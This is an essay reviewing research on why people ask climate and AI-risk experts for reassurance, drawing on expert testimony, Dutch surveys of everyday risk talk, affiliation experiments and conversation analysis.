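# Requests for Reassurance in Conversations About Existential and Climate Risk, and What They Mean for Risk Communication

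## What people ask for when they ask whether things will be all right

Acquaintances, audiences and journalists often want experts on climate change, artificial intelligence or other large dangers to say that things will turn out well. Psychologists call this reassurance seeking, which means asking others for signs that a feared outcome will not happen. Clinicians know it mainly from patients with anxiety disorders, and call it excessive when a patient keeps asking despite already knowing the answer. When the danger is very large, the expert may be frightened too. *A scoping review of the impact of eco-distress and coping with distress* (Calabria and Marks, 2024) cites a survey of 92 scientists from the UN's climate panel in which 61% reported anxiety, grief or distress about climate change.

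E. Johnstone, a clean energy consultant, described a typical case in the online magazine OnlySky. When friends introduced her at parties as someone who worked on the environment, the other guests used to nod and change the subject. Later, strangers began to stay on the topic, saying that the news about climate change sounds scary, but "is it really that bad?" Johnstone wrote that "no soothing summary or calming clarification" settles the question. Her answer is yes if "that bad" means that grandchildren will lack reliable water and food on the land that fed their grandparents. She thinks the guests are asking how seriously to take the news, which many of them distrust. On that reading they want information, though the word "really" invites a no.

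In 2018 the climate scientist Kate Marvel wrote in On Being's *We Need Courage, Not Hope, to Face Climate Change* that audiences at her talks "want to be told that everything will be all right in the end". The organisers who invite her say that the subject is bleak and ask for a happy story. She had none to offer, because she saw no hope of reversing the changes under way. She recommended courage, by which she meant the resolve to do well with no promise of a happy ending. Seven years later Scott Simon of the US radio network NPR asked her in an interview what gave her hope. In the transcript, WKAR's *In 'Human Nature,' author Kate Marvel explores climate change through nine emotions*, she says that she will dodge, calls it "the wrong question", and lists things that people already know how to do, such as generating electricity differently and building walkable cities. Asked about hope, she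 also says that she does have it, adding, "Sure, why not?" Her outlook had evidently brightened since 2018, but she still objected to the question.

Journalists ask Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who thinks the world is on course to end, how he is coping, he reports in *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity*, an essay of December 2025. He thinks that a few have become worried themselves and want to know whether there is a key to coping, but that more often they are planning a story about a tortured soul for readers to stare at like an animal in a zoo. Neither kind of journalist is asking him to say that AI will turn out fine. The worried ones seem to want help living with a fear they already take seriously, whereas Marvel's audiences, as she describes them, want the fear taken away.

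### The dangers and the settings

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. Yudkowsky writes about existential risk in this sense. Catastrophic risk is a wider term for any risk of harm on a very large scale, including disasters that humanity would survive, such as a pandemic that kills a hundred million people. Humanity would survive most of the harms that Johnstone and Marvel describe, although Johnstone, like many writers, calls climate change an "existential crisis".

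What "all right" could mean depends on the scale of the catastrophe. Extinction would spare nobody, so the question has one answer for everyone. In a lesser catastrophe, humanity may survive while the person asking does not, and some people are already losing their homes. In The Nation's *Climate Grief Hurts Because It’s Supposed To*, a columnist who had recently evacuated New Orleans ahead of a hurricane took the question "What gives you hope?" as a plea to be told that it will be OK, and refused to say so because "for a lot of people, it's not OK."

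Risk communication is the exchange of information and judgements about danger between experts, authorities and the public, such as a flood warning or a press conference about a new virus. Risk talk is informal conversation about danger among people who know each other or meet socially. Johnstone does both when talking to a guest at a party, because the guest wants an expert's judgement but also expects Johnstone to behave like any other guest and not spoil the evening.

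### Reassurance and its neighbours

Reassurance is something said or done to reduce a person's worry about a threat, whether or not it is accurate. Medical researchers use the word in much the same way. *Developing and testing a measure of consultation-based reassurance*, a study of patients with back pain, counts any behaviour by a physician that could lower a concerned patient's worry. *It's no good but at least I've always got it*, an analysis of older people's use of assistive technology, quotes the dictionary sense, to restore confidence or allay fears. Neither definition requires accuracy, and the second paper's title is an example of comfort drawn from something that does not work.

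Information overlaps with reassurance, because good news calms people. A patient who hears that the scan is clear gets both the fact and the comfort. Doctors rely on this overlap when they reassure patients by explaining, and *Patient-centered consultations for persons with musculoskeletal conditions* lists this "cognitive reassurance" as one of four components of reassurance in primary care. Bad news can inform people without reassuring them, by giving them a more accurate view that leaves them no less worried.

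Emotional support helps someone bear a worry without making any claim about how likely the feared outcome is. Sitting with someone before an operation is support, while telling them that it will go well is reassurance. *Why Do People with OCD and Health Anxiety Seek Reassurance Excessively?* (Halldorsson and Salkovskis, 2017) draws this distinction for clinical use. A person who seeks support wants encouragement or assistance "to cope with feelings of distress", whereas a person who seeks reassurance excessively turns to someone who may have threat-relieving information and wants to feel more certain of being safe from harm. Halldorsson and Salkovskis interviewed twenty patients about both behaviours, ten with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) and ten with health anxiety. Seven of the ten with health anxiety could not recall ever seeking support for their fears, even after the interviewer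 explained the term and gave examples. Five of those seven could not distinguish support from reassurance, which they saw as a form of support.

This was a small group of people with a diagnosis, and their fears, unlike a fear of rising seas, mostly exaggerated the danger. We can't infer from them how many party guests confuse the two. But their example shows that a person can sincerely not know which one they want, so an expert cannot always find out by asking.

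A person can follow good advice about what to do and remain as frightened as before. In an interview published as Christ & Cascadia's *Saving Us* (2022), the climate scientist Katharine Hayhoe said that people always ask what gives her hope, and then always ask what is the most important thing they can do. They evidently do not take her answer to the first question as an answer to the second.

Requests for hope are harder to interpret, because the word covers both a wish and a forecast. *Ayana Elizabeth Johnson on Moving From Resolve to Action*, an excerpt from the marine biologist's 2024 book, points out that dictionaries define hope by both desire and the expectation of a good outcome. Johnson has the desire "in abundance" but thinks the expectation is unreasonable. A contributor to Climate Outreach's *The Coming Climate Disruptions* describes a "grounded hope" that doesn't require believing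 things will end well. Reassurance concerns only the expectation. An expert can therefore offer hope and still disappoint the person who asked for it, and some climate activists think this is what usually happens. "You're not asking for hope, you're asking for reassurance", one of them wrote in DemCast's *Stop asking climate activists what gives us hope* (2019).

### What the question can mean

"Are we going to be all right?" is phrased as a request for a forecast, and sometimes it is one. In those cases, the asker wants to know what is likely to happen, how likely it is, and by when, and would welcome a numerical estimate.

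Others already have a rough forecast from the news and want to know how much a sensible person should worry. This is what Johnstone hears in her party question. Probabilities alone can't settle this, since two people can accept the same odds and disagree about how much of their attention the danger deserves. How experts themselves behave may be better evidence. Ezra Klein, a New York Times columnist, noticed that people who had devoted their lives to fighting climate change kept having children, and began asking them why, according to the extracts in Hot Air's *Ezra Klein makes the case for having kids despite climate change* (2022).

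A person may also ask because worrying alone is unpleasant. Johnson came to hear "What makes you hopeful?" both as "Can you please give me hope?" and as a request to learn "how you, how I, can keep going". The second is a request for company, and a good answer would be "I'm scared as well, and this is how I get through the week".

People may also want someone with standing to give them permission to stop thinking about the danger. *No one in my org puts money in their pension*, a first-person account by a newcomer to AI risk, offers a rare view of this from the asker's side. In the summer of 2018, the narrator had been thinking about the philosopher Nick Bostrom's arguments about AI for weeks, felt the danger closing in like a storm, and was "looking for shelter". In a London restaurant, the narrator said they could not see how anyone would set policy for such things. A friend responded to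 the fear behind the remark, saying that the risk was probably small and far away.

Finally, the question can be a way to end the discussion. Someone who has listened to ten minutes of bad news says "but we'll be all right, won't we?" in the tone people use to say it's getting late. Almost any mild reply will do, and someone who gives a long, careful one has misunderstood the question.

### A test

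One way to tell a request for comfort from a question is to consider whether the asker would treat a true but frightening answer as an answer, even if it upset them. Someone who wanted a forecast and hears a bad one will ask about the reasons, the timing, or what to do. Someone who wanted comfort will tend to argue with the answer, ask again in other words, or try another expert. Halldorsson and Salkovskis heard about the same behaviour from their patients. When they were not reassured, most patients kept asking the same person until they were, or went to someone else. One man with health anxiety described his reaction to unwelcome replies as "you're not giving me the right answers".

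The test can mislead in two ways. First, a person may reject a frightening answer because they distrust the expert, which is fairly likely among audiences who distrust the news. One can check for this by considering whether they would be as skeptical of a cheerful answer with equally weak evidence. Second, a person who wants company may accept a frightening answer if it is given with sympathy, so accepting it does not prove that they wanted facts. In this case, it helps to imagine a sympathetic reply that leaves out the odds. If that reply would satisfy them, they were asking for emotional support.

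Three kinds of asker are hard to sort even so.

**A parent asking for a child.** Klein has written that the question he hears most often is whether to have children, given the climate crisis they will face. *Childless adults aren't saving Mother Nature*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece that scorns the worry, quotes him. Parents who already have a daughter ask instead whether she will be all right. Their question is partly practical. A frightening answer about heat or flooding could help the family decide where to live, and a parent who wants that kind of answer will go on to ask about places and decades. But the same parent may also have to say something to a nine-year-old, and the frightening answer is no use for that, even if it is true. So the test has to be applied separately to the parent and the child, and the results can differ. An expert can give some comfort in good faith. Marvel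 told Klein that she rejects, as a scientist and personally, the idea that children are doomed to unhappy lives. This is much weaker than "she will be all right", and it is compatible with what Marvel wrote in 2018, that today's adults are sending their children to live on an unfamiliar planet.

When a student deciding whether to study law asks an AI researcher whether the degree will be worth anything in ten years, a frightening answer is useful because it might change the decision. The student needs advice as well as a forecast. If the student enrolled last month and has now asked four people, the question looks more like a request for reassurance. A question with no decision attached is harder to interpret. In *We Get Questions*, on the Carnegie Museum of Natural History's website, Patrick McShea recalls a high school student in an environmental science class who said "Tell me what gives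 you hope?" and left him scrambling for a clear and honest reply. The student may have wanted comfort, or may have been curious about how an adult who knows the facts lives with them.

A journalist who asks this at the end of an interview is not the person the answer would comfort. The DemCast piece says that everyone who speaks on climate panels knows what follows "okay, last question", and attributes the question to a belief that events should end on a high note. The Nation's columnist describes a similar belief among editors, that an audience left without hope will turn away. The interviewer then asks because the format calls for a hopeful ending, and a frightening answer fails because it spoils that ending, whatever the interviewer personally wants to know. When Marvel declined to give a hopeful answer, Simon simply went on to his next subject, as someone would who needed to fill the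 closing slot. But if Yudkowsky is right about the motives of the journalists he describes, most of them would welcome a frightening answer as good copy. He may be judging them too quickly. A reader replied that such a journalist might be giving him an opening to talk about the danger itself.

### The claim under examination

Complaints about these questions tend to rest on an argument that runs roughly as follows.

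1. People who ask whether things will be all right want comfort more than they want facts.
2. Experts on catastrophic risk often cannot give that comfort truthfully.
3. So risk communication that only supplies facts misses what people asked for.

The first premise is a claim about why people ask, and most of the testimony for it comes from the people they ask. These recipients chose to write about the question, often because it annoyed them. Johnson has heard it "ad nauseam", the columnist in The Nation found it "obnoxious", and the activist on DemCast called it exasperating. Their reports show that people do ask, but not how often, because an expert whom nobody asks has no reason to publish an essay about it. Tavi Murray, a glaciologist, had the opposite experience. In *No one talks about it*, she had worked for decades before anyone asked how she felt about the changes at the poles, and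 it was a twelve-year-old with a class project who asked.

Experts may also assume that people want comfort when they have not said so. In *Do not start arguments you cannot finish*, an AI safety researcher explains that he gives the woman in the next seat on a plane a mild version of his work because she "doesn't want to hear that we're all going to die". He may be right, but he did not find out, and he admits that he wanted a quiet flight. The picture is less clear when researchers ask the public directly. A survey summarised by Ballew, Verner and Carman in *What do Americans want to know about climate change?* found that 44% would ask an expert about solutions, far more than would ask about impacts.

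Whether the second premise holds depends on the expert and the exact question. Johnstone can honestly say that nobody will need a seat to Mars this decade. Marvel, in Physics Today's *Kate Marvel on the physics and emotions of climate change* (2025), contrasts climate change with an asteroid that people can do nothing about, and says that scientists know how to fix climate change. Both remarks are comforting and sincere, but an anxious audience is likely to want a promise that people will fix the problem, and neither woman gives one. Experts on AI disagree about the danger itself, so one researcher could honestly answer "probably, yes" while Yudkowsky would be lying if he said the same.

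The conclusion needs only the first premise. If people want comfort, giving them a graph doesn't meet their request, whether or not comfort is available. The second premise rules out the obvious remedy of comforting them. The argument is aimed at the information-deficit model, a familiar idea in science communication that the public lacks facts and experts should supply them. *Narratives of hope and concern?*, a 2025 study of how audiences respond to climate scientists, notes that the model is still common in research and practice, although the field has been moving towards dialogue and emotional engagement. A defender of plain facts could accept both premises and the conclusion but still present only the facts, on the ground that experts owe the public an accurate account whatever the public asked for.

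## Whether people discussing danger want comfort or information

Researchers have mostly treated everyday talk about danger as a way of passing on information. In her doctoral dissertation at Leiden University, *Making sense of risk together*, Perlstein (2026) examined that assumption with two surveys of Dutch adults. In the first, she and two colleagues asked what sort of conversation about a risk people would prefer, and respondents favoured exchanging information. In the second, she asked people why they had started their most recent conversation about a risk, and they rarely said they had been looking for information.

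### Choosing between imagined conversations

Perlstein, Kantorowicz and Kuipers (2025) used a conjoint experiment in the first survey for *Preferences for Risk Conversations in Everyday Life*, in August 2024. Researchers use this method to find out which features of a complicated option drive people's choices. Respondents read short descriptions of two imaginary conversations, side by side, and picked the one they would rather join. They did this eight times, with new descriptions each time.

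Each description listed seven attributes. Four described the conversation partner: their gender, how much they knew, how concerned they were, and what they seemed to want from the conversation. Two described whether the partner was the respondent's friend, relative or colleague, and how close the two were. The last was the topic, which could be floods, pesticides, infectious diseases or lifestyle diseases.

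The researchers assigned the attributes at random, leaving out combinations that made no sense, such as an unconcerned partner who wants to feel less anxious. Well-informed partners were therefore about as likely as ignorant ones to be close relatives, women, or worried, so if people picked them more often, it was because of their knowledge. The researchers report each effect as a change in the probability of picking a conversation, averaged over the other attributes, so an effect of 0.09 means nine percentage points.

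The sample came from a commercial online panel, with quotas for age, gender and education. Of 1,774 people who responded, the researchers dropped 528 for rushing and 45 for not consenting, leaving 1,201 with an average age of 52.

Respondents cared most about a partner's knowledge, and were 21 percentage points more likely to choose a very well-informed partner than an uninformed one. They were 10 points more likely to choose a very close partner than a distant one, and 8 points more likely to choose a relative than a colleague. The researchers also compared partners with different motives against one who wanted to persuade the respondent to take more precautions. Respondents were 9 points more likely to choose a partner who wanted to exchange information, 6 points more likely to choose one who wanted "to feel less anxious", and 5 points less likely to choose one who urged fewer precautions.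 The researchers had expected people to prefer a partner who urged fewer precautions to one who urged more.

The anxious person in this design is the partner, so the 6 points measure how willing people are to listen to someone else's worry, compared with being told to be more careful. None of the four motives was to comfort the respondent, so respondents could not choose comfort for themselves. Comparing the 9 with the 6 therefore doesn't show that people want information slightly more than comfort. The result is more informative about people who receive requests for reassurance than about those who make them. Perlstein and colleagues had predicted that people would avoid concerned partners to spare themselves the effort, but found no clear sign of it, which is mildly good news for anyone who dreads being a burden.

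The preference for knowledgeable partners is the better evidence that people want facts, but people who want comfort also have reason to prefer someone well informed. A doctor's assurance that a lump is harmless comforts a patient much more than a cousin's does. Perlstein and colleagues add that people may have chosen well-informed partners partly because that choice looks sensible.

Respondents who rated the four risks as high were more willing than the others to talk to a very concerned partner, by 4 points, and to one who pressed them to take more precautions, by 5 points. This is harder to reconcile with a general wish for comfort, because frightened people who mainly wanted to be calmed should have been less willing to talk to such partners. The researchers suggest that people who rate the risks as high prefer partners who confirm their concern, which might then grow.

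Floods were the only topic connected with climate change, and respondents preferred to talk about infectious diseases (by 7 points) or lifestyle diseases (by 5). *Who Talks About Flood Risks and Climate Change Adaptation?*, a survey of three countries, classed about half of its respondents as "non-communicators" on flood risk and adaptation. Another 40% discussed these topics with two to four people. The acquaintances who ask an expert about the climate may therefore be an unusual group.

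### Why people say they started talking

In the second survey, in February 2025, Perlstein asked people to recall the last time they had started a conversation about a health risk. They explained in their own words why they had brought it up and what they had got out of it, using at least fifty characters for each answer, and ticked the feelings they had afterwards. She received 1,493 responses and kept 960, after removing those that had almost no content or appeared to come from bots. She then sorted the explanations into themes and compared motives with outcomes in 808 cases.

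| Motive for starting the conversation | Cases | Share | Most common outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social alignment | 206 | 25.5% | An emotion (28%) |
| Emotional relief | 143 | 17.7% | An emotion (38%) |
| Keeping each other up to date | 134 | 16.6% | Help or support (37%) |
| Seeking and giving help and support | 116 | 14.4% | Help or support (52%) |
| Collective problem-solving | 86 | 10.6% | An action, planned or taken (72%) |
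| Exchanging information | 70 | 8.7% | Information (34%) |
| Influencing behaviour | 53 | 6.6% | Help or support (91%) |

Emotional relief is about twice as common as exchanging information, which ranks second to last. This seems to support the premise, but relief accounts for fewer than one case in five. The largest group, social alignment, covers people who wanted to work out with others how to see a danger and what a reasonable person does about it. They talked over something in the news, compared memories of the pandemic, or discussed whether people should get vaccinated. They wanted to know what their family and friends thought, rather than to get facts about the hazard or hear that it would pass. Johnstone's party guests seemed to be asking how seriously to take climate news, so they would fit better here than under relief.

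The low figure for information also depends on how Perlstein defined her categories. She counted telling relatives about one's own health as keeping each other up to date, and asking for advice as seeking help. Someone else could reasonably classify both as exchanging information. Moving only the updates into that category would raise it from 70 cases to 204, a quarter of the total and level with social alignment. Her coding is defensible, since telling a relative about a sore knee is different from researching its risks, but the 8.7% should not be quoted as a measure of how much people care about facts.

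Information was the main outcome in 81 cases, and in 57 of those the person had started the conversation for some other reason. Perlstein describes information as often a by-product of talk that has other aims, as when someone complains about a problem and comes away with a suggestion. But of the 143 people who began in search of relief, only 5 named information as what they got.

The conversations didn't reliably soothe people either. Respondents ticked "worried" most often (269 times), more than "connected" (256) or "relieved" (204). Many were probably talking about cancer or a parent's heart problems and would have been worried anyway. Still, a conversation can leave a person worried but less alone with the worry, and some of them may have wanted that.

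Perlstein thinks the two surveys' results differ because people imagine risk talk as more informative than it is. That may be so, but participants were also asked different things. In the experiment they judged what the other person wanted, and in the second survey they described what they had wanted themselves. A woman might start a conversation about a mole because she is frightened, and still choose a partner who likes to exchange information because she needs somebody who knows about moles.

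### Dangers that nobody can deal with alone

Motives varied with the danger. When people talked about their own bodies, they mostly gave news of an ailment or expressed worry and frustration. With infectious diseases, the most common motive was to discuss how to view the disease and whether to act on it (53 of 261 cases), followed by making sense of a news story (27). Worry was not among the five most common. The pattern was similar for what Perlstein calls external health risks, which include unsafe food, medicines and pollution. Of those 52 cases, 10 were about something in the news, 8 reflected on a shared risk, and 5 expressed worry about the future.

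From this she concludes that when a danger is a collective responsibility, people use conversation mainly to agree on an interpretation and, if they can, a strategy. She gives climate risk, epidemics and pollution as examples. The evidence for climate is thin, because only 19 of the conversations concerned environmental risks of any kind, compared with 113 about COVID-19 alone, so the finding comes mostly from conversations about viruses. AI would hardly have come up, because the questionnaire asked about threats to the body and gave a new virus and medication side effects as examples.

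The two most common outcomes of talking about external risks, with 8 cases each out of 50, were gathering information and losing some faith in society, usually in the government or the food industry. Neighbours who discuss a polluted river, for example, may agree that nobody is dealing with it, which gives them a shared interpretation but no comfort.

Another part of the dissertation suggests why people talk about unfamiliar dangers. Perlstein asked 1,329 people from the first survey how far they would discuss the risks and benefits of six activities, pairing each widely accepted activity with a similar but less accepted one. People were more willing to discuss the risks of smoking than of drinking, of climbing than of skiing, and of eating raw egg than of eating sushi. On a ten-point scale, smoking averaged 6.5 and alcohol 5.7. Her explanation is that society has already made up its mind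 about sushi, so there is little to discuss. The link with social acceptance was weak, and she warns against applying it beyond lifestyle risks. If it did extend to AI, where few social habits have had time to form, we would expect people to ask each other's views a good deal before deciding whether to be afraid.

Leiden University's interview *What do sushi, climbing and smoking having in common?* (2026) describes an elderly man who was afraid of falling on walks. When he told his family, they offered to walk with him rather than discuss the odds of a fall. The offer reduced both the danger and his fear, which neither a statistic nor a kind word would have done. Families can do this for many everyday risks. But accompanying a friend who is afraid of rising seas does not lower the sea level, so one of the best ordinary responses to fear is mostly unavailable when the danger is global.

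These findings may not apply to experts, since the respondents were all Dutch adults on an online panel. In the experiment they stated what they would prefer, and in the second survey they reported what they remembered. Nobody recorded a conversation. People may also leave out motives that embarrass them, such as wanting a spouse to tell them it was nothing.

Perlstein defines risk talk as informal conversation between laypeople who know each other. This excludes a conversation between a climate scientist and a stranger at a party, where the stranger may want something else. People could well go to their families for sympathy and save their factual questions for the rare occasions when they meet an expert. The interest in solutions that Ballew and colleagues found among Americans is consistent with this pattern.

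### Whom frightened people want to be with

Psychologists began studying a simpler version of the problem in the 1950s. Stanley Schachter, an American social psychologist, wanted to know whether fear makes people seek company, and if so, whose. In experiments published in 1959, he told one group of women students that they were about to receive painful electric shocks, and another that the shocks would be mild and painless. According to Macmillan's *Schacter’s Affiliation Experiment*, a textbook publisher's account, he then told the women they would have to wait ten minutes, either alone in a small, comfortable room or together in a larger classroom. They wrote down which they preferred and how strongly, and the experiment ended without anyone receiving a shock. Of the 32 women who expected pain, 63% wanted to wait with others, compared with 33% of the 30 who expected mild shocks.

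This could still mean that frightened people want distraction, or a kind face. So Schachter ran a follow-up in which every participant expected painful shocks. One group could wait alone or with others who were also about to be shocked, and the other could wait alone or with people who were not. Scientific American's *Crowds versus company* recounts that the wish for company disappeared in the second group. The groups were small, with ten women in each, but the difference was large.

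A simple theory of comfort does not easily explain this result, because people who face no shock are calm and could have soothed the participant for ten minutes. A simple theory of information does not easily explain it either, because the women in the waiting room knew no more about the shocks than the participant did. Schachter's explanation was that people in an unfamiliar danger are unsure how frightened they should be, and look at others in the same position to find out. This resembles the social alignment that Perlstein found sixty-odd years later in conversations about viruses. Rofe, a psychologist who tested Schachter's explanation against a rival, preferred a "utility" account, in which people join others when being with them would help with the particular threat, and keep away when it would not.

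In a study published in 1989, the psychologists James Kulik and Heike Mahler asked patients who were about to have heart bypass surgery what kind of roommate they would like. Patients tended to prefer someone who had already had the operation, although someone still waiting for it would have been the better choice if they wanted company in the same plight. A recovering patient can tell them things that another waiting patient can't, such as how much it hurts, when the tubes come out and what the nurses are like at night.

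Kulik, Mahler and Moore (1996), in *Social Comparison and Affiliation Under Threat*, followed 84 men awaiting a bypass. Some had a room to themselves, and the others shared with a man who was either waiting for surgery or recovering from it, and who was either a heart patient or not. Men whose roommate had already had surgery were less anxious before their own, walked more afterwards and went home sooner. Those without a roommate generally recovered most slowly. Having the same illness as a roommate may matter less than one might think. In an earlier study of 53 men before surgery, *Stress and Affiliation*, Kulik, Moore and Mahler (1993) found that the similarity of the roommate's health problem had little detectable influence.

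These studies are fairly good evidence that people facing an operation value someone who knows about it over someone who only shares their fear. They do not separate knowledge from reassurance, because a roommate who has already had the operation can describe it and is also evidence that people survive it. A cleaner test would let patients choose between a cheerful roommate who knows nothing about the operation and a well-informed one whose operation went badly, but an ethics committee would probably not approve it.

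Nobody has lived through a global collapse of civilisation and can describe the recovery, so people who fear one have no equivalent of the hospital roommate who has already had the operation. An expert on AI or the climate resembles that roommate in knowing much more than the person asking, but also resembles the companions in Schachter's classroom, because the expert faces the same danger and hasn't been through it either. A frightened person has reason to study such an expert closely, both to learn the facts and to see how frightened someone is who knows them.

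### The expert's calm as evidence

A question about feelings can also be a question about facts, though much of the criticism of people who ask for reassurance assumes otherwise. A passenger in bad turbulence looks at the cabin crew, and if they are still pouring coffee, she learns that the turbulence is probably not dangerous. "Does it keep you up at night?" and "Would you have children?" sound like requests for comfort, but a layperson could also use an expert's answers to judge the danger.

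1. I cannot judge the science myself.
2. Experts have a better idea than I do of how large the danger is.
3. What they believe about the danger affects how they feel and how they live.
4. So their calm, their pensions and their plans for children are evidence about the danger, and when I ask about them I am asking for information.

If the reasoning holds, some apparent requests for reassurance are an intelligent way of learning the facts. Each step in the reasoning has weaknesses, but the main problem is the link between belief and mood.

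**Judging the science.** Few people can check a climate model or an argument about how an AI system might come to deceive its makers, so some ask a scientist how worried she is. She could fairly answer that her mood is irrelevant, because published assessments set out the evidence and its uncertainties, and anyone can read a summary. That answer is enough for someone who trusts the assessments. It is less useful to someone who suspects that journalists exaggerate the danger and institutions play it down, and who wants to see how a particular scientist reacts without a press office involved. On AI, there is less to refer people to because experts disagree about the basic size of the danger.

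Experts know more than laypeople, but often about only part of what people fear. In May 2024 the Guardian published a survey of people who had written or edited reports for the UN's climate panel. Of the 843 it approached, 380 replied. Among those, 77% expected at least 2.5°C of warming above pre-industrial levels, and only 6% thought the world would keep to the agreed limit of 1.5°C. Many described themselves as hopeless, angry or scared, and they mostly blamed governments for failing to act. Their despair was about politics as much as physics, and climate scientists have no special insight into future elections. A layperson would be wrong to take the survey as proof that the climate had passed a point of no return.

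The survey also suggests that experts' estimates of the danger don't come from the data alone. Among respondents under 50, 52% expected at least 3°C of warming, compared with 38% of older respondents, although both groups had helped write the same reports. The younger experts may follow politics more closely, or they may be gloomier. Either way, a person's impression of the danger would depend somewhat on the age of the expert they happened to meet.

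Even if an expert knows how large the danger is, her mood is informative only to the extent that it would be different if the danger were larger or smaller, and there are several reasons why it might not be.

Temperament is the most obvious reason people's anxiety may not match how dangerous they think a situation is. Yudkowsky is composed even though he thinks the danger from AI is very high. Other people would be anxious even in a field where the stakes were low.

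People also habituate to danger. Someone who has thought about a danger every working day for twenty years usually stops feeling it every day, even though the danger is as large as before. A newcomer may therefore be more upset than a veteran, and a layperson who compares the two could conclude that the danger looks smaller the more one learns about it.

Selection is harder to correct for because it works in both directions. People often go into AI safety because the danger already frightened them, which makes the field more worried than a random group of equally well-informed people would be. But those who cannot bear the work leave, so the people who remain to be asked about it are those who cope. Outsiders cannot easily tell which effect is larger.

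Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 80% of experts would seem calm if the danger were small, and that 60% would still seem calm if it were grave, because of temperament and habit. A layperson who starts out thinking there is a 30% chance that the danger is grave should lower that to about 24% after meeting a calm expert, or raise it to about 46% after meeting a visibly distressed one. One expert's calm is therefore weak evidence, and one expert's distress is stronger, because experts are twice as likely to seem distressed if the danger is grave. If the field attracts frightened people regardless of how large the danger is, distress loses most of its advantage as evidence.

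The layperson also sees only the mood the expert chooses to show. Perlstein summarises a study by Kusumi and colleagues of how people talked about radiation after the Fukushima accident. Participants who believed the public was relaxed about the risk, or divided over it, toned down their own statements. Experts at parties have the same reason to tone down theirs, as did the safety researcher on the plane. A layperson who takes comfort from his manner is relying on a manner he adjusted for her benefit.

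Calm is not worth much either when it comes from someone who is uninformed. In early 2020 a neighbour who was about to fly to Mexico told Perlstein that the trip would be fine and that the new virus was no worse than flu. Perlstein rang her mother, and the two took the neighbour's calm as a sign of carelessness. They agreed that if people were going to be this careless, they had better take extra precautions.

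What people do with their money and their lives should be better evidence of their beliefs than their mood is, because they lose something if they are wrong. A climate scientist may smile to be polite, but politeness is unlikely to make her buy a house on a flood plain. This is why the remark about unpaid pensions in the title of the newcomer's account of AI risk has force.

Even so, the remark is hard to interpret. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone before 2050 has little use for a pension, but neither does someone who expects AI to make everyone so rich by then that savings hardly matter. Young staff on modest salaries in many other lines of work also neglect their pensions.

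Paying into a pension is even weaker evidence that an expert thinks the risk is low. Suppose an AI researcher puts the chance of a catastrophe before she retires at one in five, which most people would find terrifying. If her employer matches her contributions, £100 of savings becomes £200, and she has a four in five chance of living to spend it. That is worth £160 on average, more than the £100 she put in, so she should keep paying. A layperson who relaxes on hearing about her pension has learned only that she isn't nearly certain of a catastrophe.

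Decisions about children raise the same difficulty, and people have more reasons for making them. Klein's climate campaigners kept having children, but about a fifth of the women in the Guardian's survey said they had chosen to have fewer or none because of environmental crises. Both can be true of the same profession. People have children because they want them, and a parent may love a child while expecting it to live through some very bad decades. If a climate scientist has a baby, we can infer at most that she does not expect the child's life to be so bad that it is not worth living.

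People's behavior can also shape their beliefs. In her study of smoking, skiing, eating sushi and other activities, Perlstein compared how willing people were to do each one with how risky they thought it was. In a statistical model that let each influence the other, people who were more willing to do something rated it as less risky, but their ratings did not reliably predict their willingness. The result is only suggestive, because she questioned laypeople about leisure activities at a single point in time. But an expert who has just had a daughter has a similar motive to settle on one of the more bearable forecasts, and a researcher who gave up a good salary to work on AI safety has a motive to keep believing that the danger is real.

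A layperson can learn only a little about danger from how experts behave. One expert's calm over a glass of wine is very weak evidence. A change in someone she has known for years is stronger evidence, because temperament stays roughly the same. If a placid friend who works on AI stops sleeping, something has probably happened. Personal sacrifices across a whole profession would be stronger evidence still, if she could find out about them and rule out the innocent explanations. For most purposes, she would do better to ask the expert directly what is likely to happen, how confident they are, and which of their colleagues disagree.

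People often ask how experts feel about a danger, and they may be seeking information rather than comfort. Watching the cabin crew is a sensible way to judge danger on an aeroplane, and few people have worked through the statistics of selection effects that can make experts' feelings a less reliable guide. How people respond to a frightened expert helps show what they want. Someone who wants comfort will remember the calm expert and decide that the frightened one is the nervous type.

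## How everyday conversation moves from bad news to comfort

A party guest can ask an expert for reassurance without having arrived worried or being very worried when asking. Once somebody mentions a large danger, people need something to say about it and, before long, a way to stop discussing it. A comforting remark can provide both. Perlstein's respondents told her why they had started talking about a risk, but this kind of comfort comes up later in the conversation, and few people would remember it as a motive.

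Sociologists and linguists have recorded conversations to study how people move from bad news to comfort. Most use conversation analysis, in which they transcribe talk down to the pauses and false starts and work out what each remark does from how the next speaker responds. They make no claims about private feelings. An analyst who hears "we'll be fine, won't we?" can explain how the talk led up to the question, but cannot say how frightened the speaker was.

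### Protecting one another's face

In a 1955 essay, the sociologist Erving Goffman used the word "face" for the standing a person claims in a conversation. People normally protect each other's face as well as their own, for instance by pretending not to notice a mistake.

The linguist Greg Myers, in *Commonplaces in Risk Talk* (2007), applied this to danger. One of his examples comes from the years when people in Britain feared catching CJD, a fatal brain disease, from cattle infected with BSE ("mad cow disease"). Someone ordering in a restaurant says she doesn't worry about it. By saying so, she tells her companions that she knows about the risk and can decide for herself, and she implies that anyone at the table who does worry may be gullible or alarmist.

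News of a possible catastrophe puts people in a more awkward position than everyday bad news does. If an expert tells a guest that AI might kill everyone, believing her makes him look foolish for having just talked about his kitchen extension, while doubting her suggests that she has wasted her career. The expert also risks seeming like a crank or a bore. Saying "Let's hope it doesn't come to that" spares them both embarrassment, because the guest neither tells her she is wrong nor commits himself to doing anything.

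People offer this sort of comfort over much smaller things. In *On the interactional unpackaging of a 'gloss'* (1985), Gail Jefferson, one of the founders of conversation analysis, prints a telephone call in which a husband checks whether his wife has gone to work. She describes her morning in great detail, including a muffin and a spoonful of cereal, and he leaves several long silences. She says she then got a bad stomach ache, lay down, and woke at eleven. Jefferson thinks the detail was partly a defence against the suspicion that the wife was malingering. Her husband tells her it is okay and that "they can get along without you for a day or two". He reassures her about missing work, which she has not asked about, and does not mention her stomach. Soon afterwards he asks whether she was lying on the couch or in the bedroom, so he may not be fully convinced.

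### Closing the subject

*On the sequential organization of troubles talk in ordinary conversation* (Jefferson, 1988) sets out a rough order for conversations about personal troubles. Somebody hints at a trouble and, if the listener seems receptive, announces it. The listener sympathises while the teller gives the details, and the two may then discuss causes and remedies before they start to close the topic. Some of Jefferson's recordings followed this order well, and others only in a distorted form.

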